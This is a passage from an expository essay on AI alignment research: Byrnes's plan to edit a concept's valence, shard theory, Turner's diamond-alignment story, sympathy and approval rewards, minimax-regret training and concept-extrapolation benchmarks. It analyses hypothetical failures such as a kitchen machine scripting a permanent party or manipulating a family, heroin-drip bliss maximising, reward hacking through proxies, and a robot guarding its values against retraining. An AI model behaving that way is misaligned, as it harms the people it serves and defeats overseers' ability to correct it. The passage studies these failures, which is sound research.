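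Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, has argued that alignment likely generalises further than capabilities. One of his reasons, which Barnett also gives, is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. A reader can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write either. So in an unfamiliar situation, a system might still judge plans sensibly when it has become rather poor at making them, which would be safer than the reverse. Judging is often easier, but the argument also requires that the system act on its judgments, and that they stay accurate for plans a powerful planner has chosen because they score well.

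### Byrnes's plan: find the concept and set its valence

When a system is trained on rewards, its learning process determines which concept gets the value. In 2023 Byrnes described a plan that would avoid this. He called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment and said he had no strong reason to think it would or wouldn't work.

He introduced it with an example in which you fall in love with the moon. The person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is wonderful, and you start to feel that it is. You might spend evenings looking at it, collect pictures of it, or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would oppose a villain who wanted to blow it up. Nobody rewarded you for any of these actions. The concept of the moon gained a high valence, and every thought that contains the concept inherited some of that valence. Valuing the moon is odd, since the moon isn't a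 plan or an outcome, but people do value things in this way.

For an AI with separate learned beliefs and values, the plan would run as follows:

1. Train the system until it understands the world well enough to have the concept "human flourishing". Stop before it is able and willing to undermine its designers. Keeping it in a sealed environment might help, as might training it at first only to predict what it observes.
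2. Let it watch videos, and record which of its neurons become active when someone says the words "human flourishing".
3. Check that these neurons stand for flourishing, by studying when else they are active and what they connect to.
4. Edit the value function so that this concept has a very high valence, and set the valence of everything else to zero.
5. Let the system plan. A thought now appeals to it to the extent that it activates the concept.
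6. Limit later changes to its desires, so that the new one never fades and no other grows as strong.

Wentworth proposed something similar in 2022 under the name "Just Retarget the Search". He expects a system's beliefs and desires to be in one large learned structure, whereas Byrnes expects two structures. Wentworth is more optimistic than Byrnes.

Byrnes chose flourishing over helpfulness or obedience for a practical reason. To find the neurons for "I am being sincerely helpful", the designers would have to identify a moment when the system was sincerely helpful, and they can't judge its sincerity from its behaviour. The system can, however, observe flourishing in other people. Byrnes also rejected the idealised values that MIRI had in mind, because he couldn't say whether any concrete scene was an example of them, and a system that works by matching patterns would have the same trouble.

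### A party that outscores a career

In the simplest version of the proposal, the system scores a plan by multiplying the concept's valence by how strongly the plan activates the concept. The concept is a bundle of associations, so its activation is the sum of contributions from several features. Suppose the designers have given "flourishing" a valence of 10 in the kitchen machine, and it compares two plans. One is to help the daughter through medical school, which she badly wants but will find exhausting. The other is to stage a permanent party in which the whole family follows a script and looks like the happy people in the videos.

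| Feature of "flourishing" | Weight | Medical school | Permanent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Looking well | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Company | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| People pursuing their own aims | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Activation | | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Score at valence 10 | | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The party wins, and it still wins if the valence is raised to 100. Medical school then scores 60 and the party 73, because the valence multiplies both plans equally. The weights determine which plan wins, and they come from the system's learning about the world, not from the designers' edit. If "pursuing their own aims" had a weight of 0.5 and the other features had weights of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, medical school would win by 6.9 to 5.5 at the original valence.

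Byrnes had considered a related worry, that the system might trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. He thought it wouldn't, because that plan would be bad by its present values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and arrange to forget that it was paper. His answer is convincing for self-deception, but the machine isn't deceiving itself about the party, since it knows that it wrote the script. The party scores well because the bundle that the machine learned gives heavy weight to features that a party has.

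With only two plans to compare, the machine could easily have chosen well by luck. A capable planner considers thousands and picks the one that activates the concept most. Small errors in the weights matter more as the planner improves, since it has more chances to find a plan that activates the concept strongly because of those errors.

### What else could go wrong

Byrnes himself listed other problems with the plan. The neurons recorded in step 2 might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or a person saying them in a video. This is Arbital's strawberry problem again, and step 3 is supposed to catch it. The system also has to regard the real world as real and videos as only videos. That might require giving it a robot body for part of its training, an expense that a competitor might decide to avoid.

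Setting every other valence to zero creates its own problem, because a real planner needs habits and has to find steps like recharging its battery somewhat appealing in themselves. A perfect planner could work out that it should recharge because flourishing depends on it. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps regain some valence from the goal they serve. They should end up with less valence than flourishing, but nothing in the system marks them as only a means to it. When the system reflects on its life, it might decide that some of these steps were what it really cared about. Byrnes hoped that flourishing would remain by far the strongest desire, or at least that the others wouldn't overwhelm it.

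The system might also take the word "human" too strictly and stop people from changing themselves, because a much-altered person matches the concept poorly. The designers also have to make their edit after the system understands flourishing but before it can resist, and that period might be short. Finally, a mind with one enormous desire would be unlike any person or animal, so Byrnes had no experience to draw on.

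### When the concept comes apart

In 2023 he simply hoped for the best about concept extrapolation. By 2025 he had become more pessimistic, mainly because of this problem. In his later essay, he points out that the edited desire stays the same while the concept it is attached to keeps changing as the system learns.

One of his examples is an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom a helpful machine could talk out of their faith. The person might be happier and better informed, but would lose what they most wanted to keep. Some associations of "helpful" favour persuading them and others oppose it. The designers gave the whole concept one valence and never specified which associations should take priority. The machine might choose arbitrarily or be paralysed, or it might give up the muddled concept and build better ones. New concepts start with a valence of zero, so the machine would understand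 the fundamentalist's situation more clearly than before but be indifferent to it.

Some researchers hope to avoid this by finding a concept that isn't fuzzy. Byrnes says this approach isn't obviously doomed, but the concept would have to stay clearly defined in every future the machine could bring about, be safe as a powerful system's overriding goal, and be useful enough to help society withstand hostile AIs. "Diamond" might meet the first condition but would certainly fail the second. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three.

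### Why "flourishing" seems easy to extend

If you ask people whether a colony of uploaded minds with no memory of Earth would be an example of human flourishing, they will usually come up with an answer after some thought. It is natural to conclude that the concept itself covers the case.

Byrnes thinks this is an illusion, because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". Many words carry approval or disapproval in this way, as when we call a friend firm and an opponent obstinate for the same behaviour. When people consider the colony, they picture it from several angles and notice how each picture makes them feel. If the feelings are good on balance, they call it flourishing. Because they consult their own reactions again each time, the concept necessarily matches their values.

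A machine with an edited valence has the concept of flourishing but not our reactions, so it can only judge how closely the colony resembles what it already classes as flourishing. Our confidence that the word applies well to new cases is therefore poor evidence of how the machine will apply it, which is one reason Byrnes expects the failures to be blatant. Giving the machine feelings like ours would help, but that would be a different plan.

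### What culture and text can supply

One objection is that language models already do better than this, since a chatbot given a description of the colony can sensibly discuss whether its inhabitants are flourishing. Byrnes replies that such cases aren't really out of distribution. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the model has read what humans feel about uploaded minds. He thinks truly unfamiliar cases will still arise, much as today's world would be unfamiliar to an ancient Egyptian.

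In the discussion of the 2025 essay, a reader questioned whether the feelings are as important as Byrnes makes them. The reader argued that much of morality comes from culture, which people build partly by reasoning about their first reactions and correcting them. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, but some people now feel them strongly because repeated exposure to the ideas changed what they value. A model that learns from text gets the results of that reasoning. The reader pointed out that Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. The reader would rather have a being with its morality in charge of the world than a randomly chosen human.

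The reader also doubted that people themselves extrapolate well. By ancient Egyptian standards, our morality has gone badly wrong because we no longer worship Ra. We think the Egyptians would agree with us if they reflected for long enough, but we would think so whether or not it was true.

Byrnes took this seriously and conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". He considers today's language models basically fine because they learned by imitating people. He worries about what will replace them, which he expects to be a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. Even if imitation survives, he expects reinforcement learning to account for more and more of the result, and competition to favour systems that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. He also disagrees about how people absorb culture. He thinks they do it because their feelings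 make them want to, particularly from people they admire. He says that no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, whereas utilitarian compassion draws on a feeling that was already there.

Researchers could narrow this disagreement by training a model only on text written before some moral question arose, then asking it the question and comparing its answer with what people concluded after debating it. Asking today's models about famous thought experiments gives much weaker evidence, because the arguments are in their training data. Passing the test would show only that the model has the concept. To test whether the concept affects its behavior, researchers would have to look at what the model does when the grader's scores conflict with the concept.

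### Concepts that depend on a mistake

A machine could also lose a concept by understanding the world too well. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that this risk applies to some of the concepts designers most want to use, including manipulation, helpfulness and respect for people's choices.

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say Bob manipulated him, because we trace the action back past Ahmed's will to Bob's. Byrnes thinks this way of tracing blame treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes of its own. But every decision has earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing or something a friend said. We manage with the mistaken picture because we can't see most of those causes. A machine that could predict Ahmed in detail would see that everything it might say to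 him, true or false, pushes his desires one way or another. It might then find no clear line between advising him and manipulating him.

Byrnes reviewed attempts to draw that line more rigorously and found none he could use. One rule would forbid the machine to change what a person wants, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. That would rule out telling people some plain facts, since the father may stop writing if the kitchen machine tells him how few novels find a publisher. Another approach is to build a machine with no preference about what people end up believing or wanting. It would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult means caring whether the other person understands it.

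The machine could also rely on people's sense of which conversations are acceptable, and Byrnes grants that this will seem the obvious answer to anyone who works on language models. He doubts it would work for a machine that also pursues some outcome in the world, such as more pleasure. People's sense of what is acceptable changes, partly because of what they hear, so the machine could respect every current norm and still gradually shift the norms towards the outcome it pursues.

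In the party example, the only feature that counted against the party was "people pursuing their own aims". The party scored 0.1 on it because the daughter wanted to be a doctor. If the machine first spends a few years gently persuading her and the rest of the family to want the party, that score rises to 1.0. The party then gets a perfect 10, whichever weights the machine has learned.

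## Do human pleasure and social feeling show that the method can work?

A newborn's rewards are crude. Milk, warmth and a familiar voice feel good, and hunger and cold feel bad. Thirty years later the same person may sit up all night with a sick friend, send money to strangers abroad, or refuse to tell a profitable lie. Few adults make it their main goal to stimulate their own reward circuits, even if they know they have them. If rewards this simple can help produce such a person, perhaps giving a machine a reward of +1 in a kitchen can help it become decent.

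Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that if people can bring about a good future, a machine that resembled them closely enough presumably could too, and that if people can't, no plan will help. This makes a suitable machine look possible, but it leaves open which parts of a person the designers would have to copy. Copying the rewards might be enough, or the machine might also need a body, a childhood and the company of equals. In a discussion of *alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant wanted researchers to work out why we trust some people, instead of treating that trust as a black box. Another thought the gap between evolved or early-learned behaviour and the hard part of alignment was "pretty massive".

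### Wanting, liking and learning

"Pleasure" covers several processes in the brain. One is learning, in which dopamine seems to signal prediction errors. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguished two others, which he calls "wanting" (the pull towards something) and "liking" (the enjoyment of it).

Rats make small licking movements when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and researchers use these movements as a sign of liking. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward pathways, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they made the same licking movements as before when researchers put sugar on their tongues, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it. Addiction can have the opposite effect on wanting, making a drug user crave the drug more and more while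 enjoying it no more than at first.

Another experiment shows that wanting depends on more than past rewards. Rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from it. The researchers then gave them an injection that made their bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while short of it. Under the temporal-difference update, the lever would have kept its negative value until a pleasant taste raised that value. The rats' brains seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with their bodies' need for salt.

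Neuroscientists still disagree about how much dopamine drives learning and how much it directly motivates behavior. Either way, the +1 reward in the kitchen example corresponds to only part of what motivates a rat, let alone a person, so humans are weaker evidence for the plain update than they first appear.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have tried to explain how crude rewards lead to human values. They call their account shard theory, and *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the main essays. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After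 many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard.

Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels when walking past a bag of them and otherwise never thinks of them. But shards can be more than reflexes. Someone whose friendship shard is active may look up trains, book a ticket and cancel a meeting to visit a friend, even though none of these actions was ever rewarded with a smile. In an AXRP interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether very capable AI would ruthlessly pursue one goal or have a mishmash of desires like these.

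In one of the collection's essays, Turner argues that the genome can't access human values. Each brain builds its concept of friendship from its own experience and stores it in its own way, so genes can't contain an instruction to value that concept, though they can specify simple detectors and rewards. If Turner is right, our complicated values grew out of signals about as crude as the kitchen machine's.

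Other influences may also have contributed a lot to human values, though. In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that shard theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning that may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a girl who decides to become a surgeon may start to care about chemistry homework she has never enjoyed. Children also learn many of their values through language, from people who were taught those values too.

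### Turner's diamond machine

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, turned the theory into a design in "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem" (2022). He wanted a plausible story in which an AI comes to care about diamonds before it is intelligent and still cares about them after it becomes highly intelligent. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The story succeeds if the AI makes enormous numbers of diamonds, even if it kills everyone. He says he made up many of the details and that some will be wrong.

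The trainers' part of the story goes like this:

1. They train a large network to predict images, text and other data, with more diamonds in the data than usual. It forms a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward.
2. They have it imitate people carrying out tasks, including people who walk up to diamonds because they want them. The network can now control a robot.
3. They reward the robot for approaching diamonds. In other scenes they replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or some other shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching.
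4. They set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each.
5. They offer gambles. Choosing a certain two diamonds brings a negative reward, while choosing a 50% chance of five brings a positive one.

The replacement scenes in step 3 serve the same purpose as the photograph taken during the family quarrel. Turner introduces them before the robot knows that it is in training, so that it can't behave well merely to protect some other value. He suggests that the trainers also look inside the network and choose scenes that it can sort correctly only by using its diamond concept.

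The size of the penalty also matters. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a scene's value is the sum of the values of its features. Suppose approaching a shiny diamond earns 1 and approaching any other shiny object earns −1. After training, "shiny" is worth −1 and "diamond" is worth 2, so a shiny diamond is correctly worth 1. But a dull, uncut diamond, which the robot has never seen, is worth 2, twice as much as any diamond in its training. If other shiny objects had earned 0, "shiny" would have ended at 0 and "diamond" at 1. A real network may not add features this simply, but the example shows how a penalty meant to remove one proxy can create a new preference.

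In step 4, walls appear only in mazes and pawns only in chess, while diamonds accompany every reward, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow strongest. He also expects this shard to keep stranger concepts from replacing it later, because it already leads to reward and little is left to reinforce them. Kamin's rats failed to learn about the light for much the same reason.

After that, the robot controls its own training. Like the kitchen machine that refused to try tampering, it avoids updates that would weaken its present values, and it might restore an earlier copy of itself whenever they drift. By this time it also has weaker shards for power, games, reward and human approval. The shards combine into a single stable goal, in which diamonds matter most, through what Turner calls a values handshake.

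Turner says he can't yet rule out several failures. The diamond concept and the diamond shard might not form properly, and other shards might displace the diamond shard. A jump in self-understanding might also disrupt it. For example, if the AI had thought it was a robot and then learned that it was running on a server farm, it might be unclear what being near a diamond meant. He regards these as ordinary research problems, some of which people could study in present systems, and prefers them to designing a grader that a superintelligence can't fool.

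### What Soares disputed

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that the training would produce both intelligence and a love of diamonds. He argued that a robot that only walks to diamonds doesn't need to think, and that tasks that require thinking also reward other things, such as understanding the world and using memory well. Turner answered that chess and mazes do require thought, and that he didn't mind if the AI also valued understanding.

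Soares also expected the robot to learn to value proxies, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or closeness to diamonds. Turner counted this among his main worries but thought fairly simple measures would probably deal with it. He asked why the AI would value such things instead of diamonds rather than in addition to them. The maze and game experiments give each of them some support. Agents often valued several features at once, but a few levels with the coin in a different place did a lot to correct the CoinRun agent.

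They disagreed most about reflection. Soares wrote that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could resolve it by caring more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. The stronger desire doesn't necessarily win. A man may love mocking his opponents, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease.

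Turner replied that an AI that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any settlement that led to few diamonds. He agreed that this needs much more thought, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. One commenter suggested that the shards most closely tied to thinking, such as a desire for power or for doing science, would have an advantage because they are active when the AI reflects. The AI might then plan around its urge to approach diamonds, as a person plans around a craving for ice cream.

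Turner's reply works if the diamond shard is still in control when the reflection begins. This requires the right value to be in place before the AI starts to protect whatever values it has. *shard theory alignment requires magic* accepts that some schedule would achieve this, but says there is no guarantee that anyone can discover it in time.

An AI can also balance its other values with making diamonds more easily than with human welfare. Turner expected an AI with several values to divide up its resources, using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples, so making staples would not interfere with making diamonds. The kitchen machine's concern for the family and its liking for their approval both apply to the same four or five people, so it can't satisfy each value with different people.

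### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Shard theory explains how a reward can attach value to friends, but not why a friend's happiness is rewarding to begin with. Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit that would explain it. The circuit is a hypothesis, which he built partly from neuroscience and partly from reasoning about what the brain would need:

1. The brain has innate detectors for faces, human voices, ways of walking and gentle touch.
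2. When these respond, they train another detector, which learns what else in the brain's activity goes with the presence of a person.
3. The learned detector comes to respond to the mere thought of a person, such as an absent friend.
4. If the thought includes how the friend feels, the brain briefly produces a trace of the same feeling, which acts as a reward or a punishment.
5. The learned detector updates only when a person is present, as described earlier.

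Hibbard's machine would have taken its reward directly from faces and voices. In Byrnes's account, faces and voices mainly teach the brain to recognise when it is thinking about someone. The reward then depends on what the brain believes that person feels.

The circuit's effect depends on whether the other person is a friend and on whether their feelings are about oneself.

| The other person is | Their feelings in general | Their feelings about me |
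|---|---|---|
| A friend or someone I admire | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to think well of me |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the enemy row out of a machine if possible, since a machine can oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. Approval reward has the widest effects. People get a little of it just by imagining how someone they admire, even a cartoon character, would see them, and Byrnes thinks pride comes from this.

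He originally linked his refusal to harm distant aliens to the pause in learning when nobody is present. In the *Notes* he says that he overstated this link, and that a pause by itself produces things like phobias. The refusal depends on a reward that responds to the belief that the aliens are suffering.

### How much sympathy is enough?

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful machine. Byrnes expects it to produce a desire for as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible, which the machine could satisfy by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or by replacing people with matter arranged to feel bliss. He thinks approval reward works against this, because it leads to pride in respecting other people's wishes and following social norms.

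The two would have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that the machine maximises bliss if its sympathy is very strong and does nothing useful if it is very weak, so some range in between should work. He presents this as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and the pessimist accepts the argument while noting that it isn't airtight.

A small calculation shows what could go wrong. Let s be the strength of the kitchen machine's sympathy. Helping with homework gives the daughter 1 unit of pleasure but subtracts 0.2 for the machine's effort, for a score of s − 0.2. A drip gives her 10 units but subtracts 5 for the machine's lost pride, for a score of 10s − 5. Doing nothing scores 0. If s is between 0.2 and about 0.53, the machine helps with the homework, but if s is any higher, it gives her the drip.

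If the machine invents a drug that gives 100 units, homework beats the new drip only if s is below about 0.05, and at that strength the machine wouldn't help at all. The workable range disappears once a drip can give more than 25 units. A balance found by testing a weak machine could therefore fail in a stronger one, unless the stronger machine's pride grew in proportion or ruled out the drip absolutely. Byrnes's optimist hopes for something like this, a machine that cares about the whole story of its life and what sort of force it is in the world.

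Approval can also go wrong. A machine that wanted admiration could turn people into adoring fans and then alter their brains to make them adore it more. To avoid this, it would have to take pride in actually being honest and helpful. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it.

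Suppose a machine were taught honesty through the approval of a man called Hugh, as people can learn it through the approval of friends. Byrnes expects the machine to learn to please Hugh instead, because Hugh would show approval in every rewarded case, but only some of those cases would involve honesty. He would rather build a machine that hates being confused and delights in understanding, hoping it would come to admire honest, clear thinkers and take pride in being one. He admits that this scheme sounds convoluted and that nobody would propose it without the human example.

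### Who counts, and does niceness survive power?

A machine with these rewards might apply them to the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or so fond of teddy bears that it spent resources on their "welfare". In people, the innate detectors reliably lead to concern for family members and not for bacteria, but concern for things in between varies. Someone who sees bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

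Motives also affect this sorting. Sympathy with someone who is suffering is unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks people decide whom to shut out partly by what feels better. A machine that suffered whenever it thought of the mourners in the kitchen could end the discomfort by helping them or by learning not to think of them as people.

Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which nobody could catch it, and the pessimist in his debate concludes that nothing would then hold it back. The optimist points out that Byrnes doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about being honest and correct, and his fear of being caught may only be a sign of that.

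The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as a powerful man who stayed sane and humble. His government imprisoned political opponents, so the example is open to dispute, and he never had anything like the power of a superintelligence. Byrnes concludes that niceness can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it comes from the right kind of motives, which don't arise automatically.

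Human decency also has outside support. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain free of the social norms and institutions that constrain people. An honest accountant has a conscience, but also an auditor, colleagues and a professional body. It is hard to tell from her behaviour alone how honest she would be without that outside support.

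### The lesson from evolution

Evolution also selected for one thing, genes that left more copies of themselves, but the result is less encouraging. It produced people who enjoy sweet tastes and sex, which used to go with nourishment and children. People now drink artificially sweetened lemonade and use contraception. They understand what sugar and sex did for their ancestors' genes, but this doesn't make them want more descendants. If natural selection was the designer, people learned proxies for the intended goal and dropped the goal once technology separated the two.

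In an essay from his and his colleagues' collection, Pope calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Evolution selected genes that set up the brain's rewards and learning rules, and each brain then learned its values from scratch during its own life. Training an AI by reward directly changes the network that will later act, which is more like what happens within one person's life. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so no reward could have strengthened a thought about it, whereas a modern language model has a concept of human welfare before its first reward.

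Pope's comparison fits better when designers reward a system throughout its training. But designers who write a reward function and then leave the machine to learn for years are in a position more like evolution's. Sweeteners are a problem for them under either comparison, because a person who learns to love diet lemonade has learned exactly what the taste buds reward, and the fault lies in what the taste buds measure.

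Human learning also looks successful partly because people judge the values it produces by standards that came from the same learning. The kitchen machine's designers, by contrast, choose their target before training begins. Parents are in a similar position when they try to pass on a particular faith or a love of music. Their children often turn out kind, but may still give up the faith and lose interest in music.

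### Addiction, cruelty and wider concern

Addiction shows that a person can come to pursue something very close to the signal itself. But most people who try an addictive drug don't organise their lives around it, and others, like Byrnes with cigarettes, never start. Their earlier values protect them, as Turner would expect. That protection probably depends on which drugs they can get, though, and chemists have now made fentanyl, which is far stronger than the opium people have used for thousands of years.

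The same thing may be happening more slowly to whole societies. Ice cream, television and virtual friends were unimaginable a hundred thousand years ago, and all trigger innate rewards very well. The pessimist in the *Notes* suspects that human progress tends towards reward hacking in the long run. The optimist answers that human culture drifts without anyone steering it, while a single powerful AI could look ahead and avoid the drift. He adds that ordinary people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that simulates a happy life.

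Cruelty is stronger evidence against the method. People who were tender with their own children have run slave plantations and death camps. Byrnes's hypothesis would explain this, because it holds that the same circuit makes a friend's pain unpleasant and an enemy's pain enjoyable, and propaganda can change whom people see as friends or enemies. Designing a machine's rewards without the response to enemies might keep it from enjoying an enemy's pain, but it wouldn't prevent indifference, which has probably led to at least as many deaths.

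But moral concern has also widened. Many societies have abolished slavery, and some people now worry about the suffering of farmed fish, which look and sound little like us. A value first learned from a few people nearby can evidently extend far beyond them. But this change took centuries of argument, and it needed people who could protest for themselves or find others to do it for them. A machine that acted on its early, narrow sympathies might leave no one able to argue for widening them.

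People with broadly the same kinds of rewards have also grown into very different adults. Byrnes plans to study how differences in the strength of people's innate drives lead to differences in personality. A designer who copied the average human drives would still not know what sort of person to expect. Human societies cope with this variation because the decent majority can usually restrain the rest, but nobody could restrain a single machine more powerful than everyone else.

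## Can the wrong value be found or prevented?

A mistaken value does least harm if people find it while they can still retrain the machine. Designers can try to prevent one by choosing the training cases carefully, by having the learner keep several possible concepts instead of settling on one, or by making the machine treat the reward they wrote as possibly wrong. They can also inspect a trained system to find the value it has learned. All of these methods are easier to use against mistakes that somebody has anticipated, so the harder test is whether they also help with cases nobody thought of.

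### Training where the machine does worst

For the Bayesian learner, one photograph taken during a quarrel was more informative than a thousand photographs of ordinary breakfasts. Such scenes are hard to find, especially if the designers don't know which proxy the machine has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a second program to search for situations where the agent has high regret, meaning the best return any policy could get in that situation minus the return the agent gets.

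Suppose a smile-seeking kitchen machine earns 1 in every ordinary scene and 0 in every quarrel, while a machine that cared about the family would earn 1 in both. If one scene in a hundred is a quarrel, the smile-seeker averages 0.99. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops once a machine is within 0.02 of the best average, the smile-seeker passes. In minimax regret training, a second program chooses the mixture of scenes, and it would choose only quarrels, where the smile-seeker's regret is 1. To pass, a machine has to keep its regret low in whatever mixture the program finds.

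Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of training. If it brings an agent within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will also come within that margin of the best return on the intended goal, in any new mixture of the same situations. The guarantee weakens gradually if the second program searches imperfectly. Training on average return has no such guarantee when the share of separating situations is no larger than the margin, as with the smile-seeker. (The proof doesn't say how often an agent would then keep the proxy, because it assumes nothing about inductive bias.)

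The program looks for high regret, not just low returns, because a search for low returns could fill up with mazes in which a wall cuts off the cheese. An agent learns nothing from those mazes, and their regret is zero because no policy could do better.

The researchers tested the regret methods on a simulated mouse in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy (the corner or the keys) in the corner maze and the chest game until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. All the regret methods worked in the corner maze at 1%. The strongest method stored the levels with the highest regret, made edited copies of them, and calculated the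 best possible return for each. It worked in all three worlds at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Nobody can calculate the best possible return in a real kitchen, so a more realistic version of the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in each level. This version worked badly in the chest game. The separating levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely scored well in them by chance. Because its best score stayed low, its estimated regret was small, and the program did not select the levels it should have. One of the regret methods did worse in that game than ordinary training.

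Minimax regret can cover some cases nobody thought of, because it doesn't require anyone to know the proxy or recognise the levels that expose it. But the program that chooses the levels can only use ones the simulator can produce. When no training level distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, a version of the method succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did.

The reward also has to be correct in the situations the program finds. Suppose the face-reading software gives +1 for the smiles in the quarrel photograph. The smile-seeker would have no regret in that scene, but a machine that tried to calm the quarrel before anyone picked up the camera might have high regret. The program would then search for scenes like this one, and training on them would make the better machine behave worse.

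Choosing extra cases is no easier with language models. *Selective Generalization* tried seven ways of teaching a model new skills without spoiling its alignment. Mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data was not enough, because the model overfitted to them. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task it was being taught.

### Keeping several concepts

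Ordinary training settles on the one concept that the learner's inductive bias favours. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several concepts at once and let a person choose between them. They cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and then it misses untreated patients.

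To explain the method, they use cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. It works like this:

1. Several classifiers, called heads, share one network. Each learns to label the training images correctly.
2. The heads also see unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the system. Training pushes their answers on these images towards statistical independence.
3. The program picks out the images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

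Making the heads' answers independent works better than making them always disagree, because a head that always contradicted another would still use the same feature. If two heads each label half the unlabelled images "cow" and their answers are independent, they agree on half the images. The training therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's and is zero when the two are independent.

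Lee and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two classifiers trained separately, which both tended to learn the background. In another task, which paired handwritten digits with pictures of vehicles, a single label was enough to pick the right head.

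### HappyFaces

Aligned AI, a company that works on concept extrapolation, built a test that closely resembles Hibbard's recogniser. Its post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes pictures of faces with a word printed across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". An ordinary network might well learn to read the word, because it is more prominent than the expression. If the network's output served as the reward for a powerful machine, the machine could get that reward by printing "HAPPY" on everyone.

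Calling the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" sad isn't automatically right either, since the designers might have wanted a program that reads text. An algorithm therefore has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told what the two features are. A person can then choose between them by answering a question about one picture in which the expression and the word conflict. The answer is more informative than an ordinary label because it shows which task the designers had in mind.

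The task's difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which face and word conflict. Aligned AI set two targets: to score above 0.9 at the lowest possible mix rate, and to get the highest average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%. The best results it reported were a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903. These results are less impressive than they look, because two classifiers that both read only the word would score 0.75 by getting every word and half the expressions right.

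Lee and colleagues' method works best at a mix rate of about 50%. At 10%, a perfect expression reader and a perfect word reader agree on nine pictures in ten. Because their answers are far from independent, the training penalises the pair of concepts it is supposed to find.

A reader of the post asked what would stop people from cropping each picture so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating because it uses the researchers' own knowledge of the features. Another comment pointed out that a system prepared for every way a concept might split would need more than two classifiers. The kitchen machine's designers would have the same problem, because they wouldn't know in advance that the concepts to separate are smiles, laughter and the grandmother's car.

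### What later tests found

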